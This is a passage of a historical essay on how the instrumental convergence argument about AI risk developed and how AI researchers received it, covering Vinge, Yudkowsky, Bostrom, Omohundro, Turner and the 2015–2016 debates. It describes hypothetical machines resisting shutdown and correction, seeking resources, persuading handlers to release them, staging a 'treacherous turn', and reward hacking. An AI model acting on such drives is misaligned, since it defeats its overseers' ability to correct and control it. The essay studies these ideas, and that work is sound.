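According to Muehlhauser, hopes of soon building a generally intelligent machine were highest between 1956 and 1973. The first setbacks came during that period. In 1966 an advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was likely to soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks couldn't do certain things, and funding for research on such networks then almost disappeared.

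In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill published a report on AI research in Britain, and the government relied on it when ending support for that research at all but two universities. The American defence research agency was reducing its AI funding at about the same time. Some histories date the first AI winter from these events.

Historians disagree about how severe the first AI winter was. Nils Nilsson, himself an AI researcher, calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Danny Hillis remembered finding MIT's laboratory in a state of "explosive growth" in 1974, though a few years later the problems looked harder. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task. One of these, R1, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. In 1981 Japan announced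 the Fifth Generation, a ten-year programme to build intelligent computers. A second winter began in the late 1980s, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. The Japanese programme ended in 1992, well short of its aims.

The second boom did little to revive the older ambition. Muehlhauser finds that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level machines as something that might arrive in the medium term. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that his field had always been "on the border of respectability", and therefore on the border of crackpottery. By the field's own estimates, the case for urgency was much weaker in 1980 than in 1965. The winters may also have caused the silence about control, but Good had already been publishing on the subject for fourteen years before Lighthill reported, with very little response.

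### Moravec and the argument for going ahead

Some people who took the danger seriously thought nobody could stop building superhuman machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that a country with such a machine would get worse decisions if it restricted the machine's information, but would virtually surrender control of the nation if it didn't. Since the machine could also bring world domination, Cade expected somebody to build it sooner or later. Other countries would then have to surrender control to machines of their own or be dominated.

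Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a similar conclusion in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that intelligent machines threaten our existence, and that even machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition with us. But he thought we had "very little choice" about building them if our culture was to remain viable. He argued that a deadly virus, a large asteroid or some other disaster will come sooner or later, and that a bigger and more capable culture is better at detecting and surviving it. If a culture grows fast enough, he argued, it has "a finite chance of surviving forever".

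The mathematics behind this is sound. A culture with a 10 per cent chance of perishing in every century will almost certainly perish eventually, and its chance of lasting fifty centuries is about half of one per cent. If growth halves the risk each century, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the culture's chance of surviving for ever is about 81 per cent.

This is a reason for a culture to keep reducing its risks, but a weak argument for hurrying to build the machines. Large asteroids are rare and the sun will last for billions of years, so waiting another century to learn how to control the machines would add very little to those risks. To justify hurrying, Moravec would need to show either that the danger from machines is smaller than the dangers they would remove during the delay, or that competitors will go ahead whatever anyone else does.

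Moravec also writes about the survival of "our culture", which is not the same as the survival of people. He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, as his title suggests, and was willing to see them take our place. If machines that carried on our science and literature replaced every human being, he could count that as a success. Someone who wants people to survive could accept everything he says about the power of machines and conclude that we should not build them.

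## How the instrumental convergence argument was put together, 1993 to 2012

By 1990 several people had described machines that might escape human control, but none is known to have published a general reason why a machine with a harmless task would try to escape it. A few writers, most of them outside AI research, worked out that reason over the next two decades.

### Vinge on locking a machine up

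Vernor Vinge, the mathematician whose novella had carried Minsky's warning of 1984, told a NASA symposium in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In his paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He took the idea of a runaway from Good, but complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences".

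Vinge's main contribution was an argument about confinement. The engineer Eric Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were a threat, but thought people could keep them behind rules or physical barriers and examine their results before using them. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. While a master spends one minute reading a note, the prisoner has nearly two years to write the next one. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could eventually think of "helpful advice" that would also happen to set him free. He also thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than its rivals, so competitors would build the more dangerous kind.

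Vinge's example makes it more plausible that correction would fail, because the prisoner is working against its masters, whereas Wiener's operators lose control because their machine is fast. But Vinge doesn't explain why a machine would want to leave. Readers who imagine themselves in the house assume it has a motive without noticing, because people dislike captivity, but a machine that wanted only to prove theorems might not mind being confined.

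The idea of a singularity may even have drawn attention away from the missing premise. Vinge chose the word because he thought our models would stop working at that point, and if they did, nobody could predict that superhuman machines would seek resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) answers this with an analogy to chess. Someone playing a vastly stronger program can't predict its next move, but can predict very confidently who will win. Similarly, a machine's plans may be unpredictable even though some of its intermediate aims are predictable.

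Vinge also remarked that radical ideas used to take decades to spread and now seemed to take about eighteen months, but his own ideas took much longer than that to reach most AI researchers.

### The Extropians and *Creating Friendly AI*

Much of the next stage took place on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of transhumanists who hoped to use technology to greatly extend human lives and abilities. According to Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), Bostrom joined in the 1990s, and the community also included Yudkowsky, Drexler and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg.

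The list is hard to use as historical evidence. Its surviving public archive is incomplete, particularly for the early years, so someone may have posted the whole argument there long before anyone published it. The list also makes independent discovery hard to establish. Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote about machines with harmless goals and disastrous effects within about two years of each other, but Ough says that they often corresponded. The timing is therefore weaker evidence that the idea was ready to be found, since this may have been one discovery.

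On 18 April 2001, Yudkowsky told subscribers in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001) that a first version of his work on Friendly AI was circulating. He had planned it as a small addition to another paper, but after eight months it was twice as long as the rest of that paper. The Singularity Institute launched the finished version in June. Burden et al. report that the institute meant to build advanced AI itself at that time, and only later turned to the safety problems that other people's systems would pose.

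In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that safety has to come from a machine's goals. He thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the machine by force. He also ruled out any method that depends on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would stop working as the machine improved. Unlike most earlier writers, he warned against attributing human motives to machines. He held that selfishness is a product of evolution, and that a machine without that history would not naturally resent its makers.

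The book contains an example of a machine that causes harm for a reason other than resentment. Yudkowsky writes that a sceptic might object to a short definition of friendliness by imagining an AI that has to solve the Riemann hypothesis and turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. This is very close to Minsky's example, though Yudkowsky doesn't mention Minsky here. The example was therefore in print by June 2001, and it was probably already familiar to people who discussed the subject, since Yudkowsky attributes it to sceptics in general. The passage doesn't help to date Minsky's own remark.

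Yudkowsky replied that the scenario is alarming only because everyone can see that the behaviour is unfriendly. He suggested that a machine might not need special restrictions if it fully understood the judgements people use to see this. This proposal is meant to avoid the disaster in one case. The argument for instrumental convergence also requires noticing that the same reasoning works for almost any other task.

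### Bostrom's paperclips

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, made the idea much easier to remember. In this six-page paper, well-meaning programmers mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of making paperclips, and it turns first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The example is a little less clear than the one about the Riemann hypothesis, because matter is an ingredient of paperclips as well as a means of making them, whereas computers are only a means of finding a proof.

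The paper also gives a general argument for one of the convergent means, keeping one's goals unchanged. If someone's top goal is X, and changing himself into someone who wants Y would make X less likely, he has a reason not to change. Bostrom presented this as good news, since a machine that started out friendly would stay friendly. But the same reasoning gives the paperclip machine a reason to resist anyone who tries to correct it, and elsewhere in the paper he says it would resist "with all its might". The paper gives no comparable argument for survival or resources.

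Bostrom cited "preliminary experimental evidence" that a machine confined to communicating by text could persuade its handlers to release it. The evidence came from two role-playing sessions in 2002, in which Yudkowsky played the machine over a text link and persuaded people who had expected to refuse. He didn't publish the transcripts. Two conversations are very weak evidence about machines, but they do count against the assumption that a handler's firm intention to refuse is enough to keep a machine confined.

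In 2003 Bostrom was one of the people who took the danger from superintelligence most seriously, but he still wanted it developed as soon as possible, with great care, because it could protect people from other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology. If each technology carried a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology came first, people would face both risks, which together come to 36 per cent. If superintelligence came first and then removed the other danger, they would face only the 20 per cent risk. But this advantage would disappear if hurrying raised the risk from superintelligence itself above 36 per cent.

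### Omohundro's chess robot

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, generalised the argument. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which he posted that November and published in a conference volume in February 2008, claims that advanced AI systems "of any design" will tend to behave in certain ways unless their designers counteract it. He called these tendencies drives. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009) is the transcript of a ten-minute presentation he gave in Memphis in March 2008. A speaker on military robots had suggested that the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that even a chess robot could be dangerous, and would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

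He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. He first argues that such a system will want to improve itself, since a better algorithm will help it pursue its goal from then on. Barriers won't stop it, because it will treat them as more problems to solve. Even if its programmers made it averse to changing its own code, it could build another program to do the forbidden calculations.

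His second step uses economics. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $100 to move to a city it prefers. Starting in Memphis, it moves to Chicago, then New York, then back to Memphis, and has spent $300 to end up where it began. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that an agent can avoid this kind of loss only if it acts as though maximising expected utility. Omohundro concludes that a system able to redesign itself will remove such flaws and write its goals as an explicit utility function.

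From there he derives the drives to protect that function, stay in operation and acquire resources. He also considers a robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to maximise the number in the register, it can stop playing and increase the number directly, which would gain it nothing if its goal were to actually win games.

### The argument in full

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom stated the second cautiously, saying that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. This is weaker than Omohundro's claim about systems of any design, and easier to defend.

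Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Nobody would say that people have a drive to fill in tax returns, but people with very different aims all do it, because failing to would cause trouble that interferes with nearly any other aim.

In its general form, the argument assumes four things about a machine:

- It chooses actions by their expected effect on some outcome.
- At least part of that outcome lies in the future and depends on what the machine does later.
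- It can represent itself, its off switch and the people around it as parts of the world that its actions affect.
- Nothing else it cares about outweighs the advantage of the means in question.

The means then follow one at a time. Most of the chess examples below come from *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016).

| Means | Why it helps a machine that wants to play good chess | When it might not |
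|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | It plays no chess once someone has turned it off | Another machine would play just as well in its place |
| Keeping its goal | A later version that also wants to play checkers will play less chess | Others will destroy it unless it changes |
| Improving itself | Better algorithms help in every later game | The change might accidentally alter its goal |
| Making copies | More machines can play more chess | The copies might compete with it for computers |
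| Acquiring resources | More computing power lets it search more moves | Taking them would cost more than they are worth |

The exceptions to the rule that agents preserve their goals are varied. Omohundro describes an agent that adopts a desire for revenge and lets others see it, to deter attacks. Bostrom adds that an agent might make itself into one that keeps its promises so that others will trade with it. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a very poor system that accepts payment to change its goals and promote a marketer's products. In each case, the change still serves the agent's original goals.

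Instrumental convergence explains why a machine with odd goals would be dangerous rather than merely useless, but the argument also needs orthogonality. If intelligence reliably led to good final goals, people could welcome a machine that gathered resources, because it would use them well.

### A small worked example

Suppose a machine can either let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose later among three others. Nobody knows its goals, so draw the values of the four outcomes independently from one continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 1/4, and staying on is best with probability 3/4. With $n$ outcomes left open, the probability is

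$$P(\text{staying on is best})=\frac{n}{n+1},$$

which is 99 per cent for $n=99$. The machine doesn't need to value its own survival for this to hold.

The result depends on the machine being able to choose later. If a fair lottery picks one of the three outcomes instead, staying on is worth their average. If the distribution of values is symmetric, that average is as likely to be below the value of shutdown as above it, so the probability that staying on is better falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

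The figure of 3/4 also depends on drawing all the values from the same distribution. If they are uniform between 0 and 1, but the designers add 0.5 to the value of shutdown, staying on is best only about 27 per cent of the time with three outcomes open, and about 49 per cent with 99. The designers may not know how to raise the value of shutdown reliably, but the figure of 3/4 describes machines whose goals nobody has tried to shape.

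### The formal versions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a more detailed model, which divides the universe into regions and lets an agent act separately in each one. The agent's options in a region depend on the resources it sends there, and its total utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes this sum.

Suppose a machine values only a factory, which needs 5 units of energy to run, and the machine has 3. It could use 1 unit to build solar panels in a nearby town and get 3 back, leaving it with the 5 it needs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan that returns at least as many resources as it uses a "cheap lunch". They prove that adding such a plan never makes the agent worse off if the plan uses only idle resources, and that the agent has a reason to add it if the extra resources make a better plan possible elsewhere.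 People in the town may object to the panels, but their objections don't change the result if the agent is indifferent to the town and can ignore their resistance.

They admit that readers who find Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The model is valuable because it makes the assumptions explicit. The agent knows exactly what each feasible plan would do and picks the best one. It treats regions as independent except for the resources it moves between them. No real machine fully meets any of these conditions.

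Alexander Turner and colleagues went further in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. They defined the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. They compared two actions where the options after the first include a relabelled copy of the options after the second, plus others. They showed that if you take any assignment of rewards and reshuffle it among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the reshufflings favour the first action as favour the second.

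In the worked example, there are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them, and one of the other outcomes does in the remaining 18. The theorems extend this kind of symmetry to environments with many steps, and their results about avoiding shutdown are clearest for agents that care almost as much about the distant future as about the present.

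But an optimal policy earns the highest possible reward, and training rarely finds one. A trained system also isn't necessarily trying to get reward at all. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in the situations it covered, which may leave the system with a collection of habits and no single aim. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that similar results hold for some decision procedures that aren't optimal, provided small changes could redirect them towards many different outcomes. Whether training produces such systems is an empirical question. Turner himself has criticised using the 2021 theorems as evidence about trained systems.

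### Objections and replies

Critics have objected to Omohundro's use of the utility theorem. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that an agent whose choices don't fit expected utility can be exploited, but that this doesn't show it will be driven to change. A machine may never meet anyone who exploits it, or its losses may be too small to justify redesigning itself. This seems right, and it weakens the claim that all advanced systems will end up with an explicit utility function. It weakens the argument about survival less, since a machine with some inconsistent preferences can still predict that it will make no more paperclips if someone destroys it. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, similarly thought Omohundro's paper much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen.

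Some critics deny orthogonality because they think a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is right and act accordingly. Bostrom replies that by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will happen on a Tuesday. The man might be irrational, but he could still be excellent at making plans. This reply shows that intelligent machines with strange goals are possible, but not how often people would actually build them. Bostrom also says explicitly that the thesis doesn't make it easy to give a machine a particular goal.

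Others expect intelligent machines to cooperate. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Mark Waser, who called ethics an attractor for intelligent behaviour, and J. Storrs Hall, who argued that powerful machines would behave well to gain from trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's own model predicts trade, but only while the agent gains more from it than from taking things by force. This reply is persuasive for a machine that could defeat everyone else, but one that would probably lose a fight has a strong reason to cooperate, so the conclusion depends heavily on how powerful the machine is.

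Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objects to the picture of AI systems for which the end always justifies the means. People, after all, pursue goals while refusing to lie or steal for them. Omohundro allowed for this when he described the drives as tendencies that appear unless somebody counteracts them, so the disagreement may be about how hard it is to give a machine limits that it won't work around.

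The philosopher Dmitri Gallow gives a more technical criticism in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagines a machine whose desires about the whole course of the world are chosen at random. Such a machine is no more likely to want a world in which it survives than one in which it doesn't. Gallow does find that its choices would be biased towards options that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. But he finds no separate bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources, and he concludes that convergence supports the prediction of catastrophe only weakly, if at all.

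The worked example fits his analysis, because staying on is the better option there by giving the machine more choices. A machine that could arrange any of three outcomes before letting people shut it down would not have this reason to stay on. His result therefore counts against the claim that nearly every logically possible goal favours survival.

A defender of the argument can reply that nobody will choose a machine's goals at random. People want machines that run companies, win contracts and do research for months at a time, and a machine usually can't do these things if it is switched off or short of money. This is probably the best reply, but it makes the argument less general. If designers choose goals that reward survival, they could also try to choose goals that make shutdown acceptable. How well they can control the goals a machine learns then matters, and nobody could test that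 properly on the machines of 2012.

### What "available" can mean

All the decision theory that Omohundro used existed by the 1950s. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem was more than a decade old in 1955, when Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes described how someone could drain money from a person with circular preferences. Around the same time, the economist Robert Strotz analysed people who expect their tastes to change and bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did by having his crew tie him to the mast. His analysis is essentially the argument that an agent has reason to protect its goals. Richard Bellman's *Dynamic Programming* (1957) explained how to value a choice by the best later choices it allows, the method used in the worked example. Bostrom acknowledges that orthogonality is related to an even older idea, David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone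 without a desire.

So the candidate dates for the argument's availability differ because they depend on different criteria:

| Date | What existed by then | Criterion that gives this date |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Decision theory, programmable machines and Wiener's badly chosen purpose | All the necessary concepts exist |
| 1965 | Good's description of a machine that outthinks people | Something in print also gives researchers a reason to combine them |
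| 2003 | The paperclip example and a general argument for keeping one's goal | A reader could generalise from a published example |
| 2008 | Omohundro's list of drives, with an argument for each | Someone has published the general argument |
| 2012 | Bostrom's two theses, with their exceptions | A published version answers the obvious objections |

The last three dates are publication dates, so each is only the latest date at which the reason could have become available. If a reason counts as available once a competent person could work it out in a few months, the choice is between 1960 and 1965. 1965 seems slightly better, because Good's machine would understand its situation better than its owners do, which made it natural to ask how it would respond if they tried to turn it off. Samuel's checkers program did not raise that question.

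Burden et al. suggest a reason for a later date by connecting the work of the 2000s with a wider trend in AI towards treating systems as rational agents that maximise expected value. In the 1970s and 1980s, many researchers wrote programs that followed rules or proved theorems, and may not have thought of these programs as wanting outcomes. But Samuel's program already chose moves by their expected score in 1959, so the idea was not new to the field.

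Better evidence against an early date is that many able people came close to the argument and missed it. Neither Good in 1970 nor Vinge in 1993 explained why a machine would try to defeat its owners' precautions. The argument could have been hard to think of even though it is easy to follow. Omohundro says that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the point about staying switched on.

The mathematics was easy, so the hard part seems to have been finding the question. Everything needed for the argument existed by about 1965, but this doesn't show that researchers with a normal interest in the subject would have found it. We would have to show that to call them negligent.

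### Who read this work

The first audiences were small and often hostile. Omohundro expected people to agree that there was a problem and start designing safe systems. Instead, he recalls, some stood up at his lectures and shouted objections such as "economics doesn't describe intelligence". Others told him that he was treating machines as human, or that his argument applied only to creatures that had evolved. The Memphis conference was the first on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with abilities as broad as a person's. Most AI researchers at the time worked on much narrower problems, so even a warm reception there would have been poor evidence of the field's opinion.

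The academic base was small too. In 2005 the computing entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for a few people to work at the Future of Humanity Institute for three years. According to Ough, they mainly studied the ethics of human enhancement in the early years, and turned more of their attention to AI only in the early 2010s. At least one philosophical reader responded quickly to Bostrom's 2012 paper. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) reconstructed the paper's argument on 3 April, a month before the date on the journal issue, and found a third thesis implicit in it, that even a machine with a benign ultimate goal might pursue it by means that aren't benign. David Chalmers had already published a long analysis of the singularity in a philosophy journal in 2010.

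The argument was also in AI students' main textbook by then. The 2010 edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* mentions Omohundro's chess program alongside Minsky's example. This is fairly good evidence that many future researchers came across the idea, though the discussion is short and comes near the end of a book of more than a thousand pages.

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the field's main professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on long-term AI futures. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. Its members, leading AI researchers, met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. One group considered the pace of progress and the possible loss of control over AI. Others looked at nearer-term disruption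 and at ethical and legal problems.

The chairs published an interim report that August. The panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of machines on a large scale. It suggested telling the public that such extreme outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But its members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study how likely it was.

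This is probably the earliest clear sign that an official body in AI research thought the concern needed an answer, which makes 2009 a possible recognition date for the field's leadership. The answer was thin, because the report doesn't appear to address the argument about survival and resources, though Omohundro had published it the year before. It also presents the panel's scepticism as a shared judgement, with little of the reasoning an outsider would need to check it.

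## How AI researchers received the argument, 2013 to 2021

In 2013, four years after the AAAI panel gave its sceptical report, Stuart Russell began telling his colleagues in public that they should take the danger seriously. He raised it on a panel at that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main meetings. Russell was harder to dismiss as an outsider than Yudkowsky or Bostrom, because he was a professor at Berkeley and had co-written the textbook from which most AI students learned.

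Russell argued that AI research would probably succeed, and that success without constraints would bring huge risks as well as huge benefits, so researchers should ask what they could do now to get the benefits and avoid the risks. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander quotes Russell's comparison with nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containing the reaction as one of their main problems. Russell also credited Omohundro and Bostrom with explaining how capable machines with the wrong values could cause a disaster, perhaps for the whole species. This is unusually good evidence of acceptance, because Russell named the reasons for his belief.

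In April 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, and its long-term effects on whether anyone can control it. They also complained that hardly anyone outside a few small non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

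Bostrom's book came out that summer. He repeated his two theses of 2012 and added an account of how quickly machines might improve. In his model, the rate at which a system's intelligence $I$ grows is

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{O}{R},$$

where $O$ is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, and $R$ is recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. While people do most of the improving, $O$ doesn't depend much on $I$. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system does most of the work itself, so $O$ rises with $I$. If $O$ is proportional to $I$ and $R$ stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If $R$ also rises in proportion to $I$, intelligence grows in a straight line, and if $R$ rises faster than that, growth slows down. The equation doesn't tell us which case is the real one, and Good's argument had left the same question open.

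Bostrom thought fast growth in machine intelligence likely enough to plan for. One project could then gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its machine to impose its goals on the world. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine with bad goals behaves well while people can still correct it and stops once they can't. If he is right, a machine's behaving well in tests is weak evidence that its goals are good.

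Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, thought Bostrom had demolished the view that people could safely ignore the subject for now, but he collected three objections to the idea of a sudden takeover:

- The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is just a name for having many good mental modules. There is no single place to improve it, so one project is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world.
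- Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve faster, which casts doubt on the role of $O$.
- Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, suspected that machines might hit a "wall" of rapidly growing complexity that also limits human brains. In Bostrom's terms, $R$ would rise steeply.

These are good objections to a forecast of rapid growth, but they don't show that a very capable machine with badly chosen goals would be safe.

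Many newspaper critics answered a claim Bostrom hadn't made. Brundage describes opinion pieces that tried to refute him by pointing out how limited existing AI was, though Bostrom had said his argument didn't assume a breakthrough was near. Some very rich readers found the book more persuasive. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it, and Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe.

### What people signed in 2015

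The Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tegmark helped to found in 2014, held a private conference on AI at the start of 2015. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded the conference, and that the guests included legal and economic experts as well as AI researchers. An open letter followed, and Galef (2015) announced it on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted just over 70 signatories that day, and more than 8,000 people had signed by the end of the year.

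The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. Signatories agreed that AI research was progressing steadily, that its effects on society would probably grow, and that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" was important, timely and ready to begin. The letter doesn't mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control, and someone who only wanted safer self-driving cars could have signed it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed, and so did Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. LeCun and Etzioni were two of the most prominent public sceptics in the following years.

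*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which was attached to the letter, goes much further. Many of its proposals concern near-term subjects such as unemployment, legal liability and autonomous weapons. But in a section on long-term control, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark make the argument about survival themselves, and call avoiding interruption a "natural subgoal". They are more cautious about the argument concerning resources, which they introduce with "it has been argued". They also quote the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion.

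Russell and colleagues justify starting this work early by comparing it with home insurance. If a house worth $300,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance of burning down each year, the owner's expected loss is $300 a year. She might sensibly pay about that much for insurance, even though she almost certainly won't need it this year. In the same way, a "non-negligible" chance that AI researchers will succeed is enough to justify a modest research budget. This is a good reply to anyone who wants a confident forecast before spending money. The comparison is weak in that an insurer pays if the house burns, whereas nobody knew whether research done in 2015 would help with the machines that turned out to matter.

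The signatories endorsed a list of research topics, one of which was the control of very capable machines. The letter is therefore fairly good evidence that senior researchers thought the topic respectable, but it can't show how many of them accepted the argument.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of technical problems that their colleagues could begin to work on immediately. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

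- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for an office free of messes, so it disables its own vision and finds none.
- **Scalable oversight.** It has to decide whether to throw out a stray object, but it can't ask people about every one.
- **Safe exploration.** It tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
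- **Distributional shift.** It learned to clean in a factory, and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

Some of these problems were already familiar from Wiener's bottle factory and Omohundro's chess robot. Amodei and colleagues restated them in terms of current machine learning and suggested experiments.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately left out the danger from superintelligent agents, on the grounds that accidents could be discussed productively without it and that raising it could lead to needlessly speculative discussion. The paper listed Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes under the heading "Futurist Community" and remarked that they had done little work on modern machine learning.

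The paper comes closest to the argument about resources in a passage on limiting a machine's influence. One measure of influence, called empowerment, is roughly how much information about the future an agent can determine by choosing its actions. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment but explained why this would fail. A button that cuts the power to a million homes gives an agent only two options, pressing it or not, so it adds at most $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of empowerment, no more than a light switch. They discuss how to measure and limit a machine's influence but do not claim that machines would tend to seek it.

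Publishing or citing the paper therefore committed a researcher only to the view that machine learning systems could have harmful accidents, which almost nobody denied. This probably helped the subject spread, because a student could write a thesis on side effects without raising the possibility that machines might kill everyone. It also makes the paper's citations poor evidence that researchers believed the four-premise argument.

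### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had led AI projects at Google before moving to the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. This could mean that the problem is too distant to matter yet, or that it is too early for anyone to do useful work on it. Neither reading conflicts with the conditional claim, since Mars could become overpopulated if enough people moved there. The second reading is the better objection because it applies to the weak point in the comparison with insurance.

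Russell later replied that a closer comparison would be a project to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. His reply is persuasive if researchers are actively trying to build very capable machines, because they then can't leave the consequences of success to others in the distant future. But it doesn't show that they can design safety measures before they know much about how those machines will work.

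LeCun took a similar position to Ng, but Alexander quotes him as saying that even if an AI uprising is very unlikely and very far off, people still need to think about it and design precautions, though they have plenty of time. Alexander concluded that sceptics and believers mostly agreed that a few bright people should start work and nobody should panic, and that they differed mainly over how soon to prepare. This seems slightly too simple, because he also mentions an expert who told reporters that smart computers "won't create their own goals", which denies one of the premises rather than disputing the date.

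### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni tried to settle the matter by asking other researchers. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI sent his question in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it had honoured for sustained contributions to the field. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41 per cent) replied.

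| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

In September he published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He reasoned that the 92.5 per cent who chose "more than 25 years" or "never" weren't worried, because 25 years is beyond the foreseeable horizon.

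In November, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. They pointed out that Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and that by Etzioni's logic we should also ignore climate change. They added that the same results could have run under a headline saying that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

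They were right about this. Etzioni asked when superintelligence would arrive, and the answers give some support to the argument's first premise, that machines may come to surpass people. The poll is evidence against such machines arriving very soon, but Bostrom hadn't claimed they would.

Their own figures are also weaker evidence than they appear. They cited a survey for which Bostrom had contacted the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machines would be bad for humanity on balance, or extremely bad. But only 29 replied, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people. Respondents could also have called the effect bad because they expected mass unemployment, without considering loss of control.

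Etzioni said he was delighted that they agreed on the need for data, and apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He didn't reject the conditional claim. According to Inverse, he thought malevolent AI was reasonable to consider over 50 or 100 years, but didn't consider it urgent.

### The exchange of 2019

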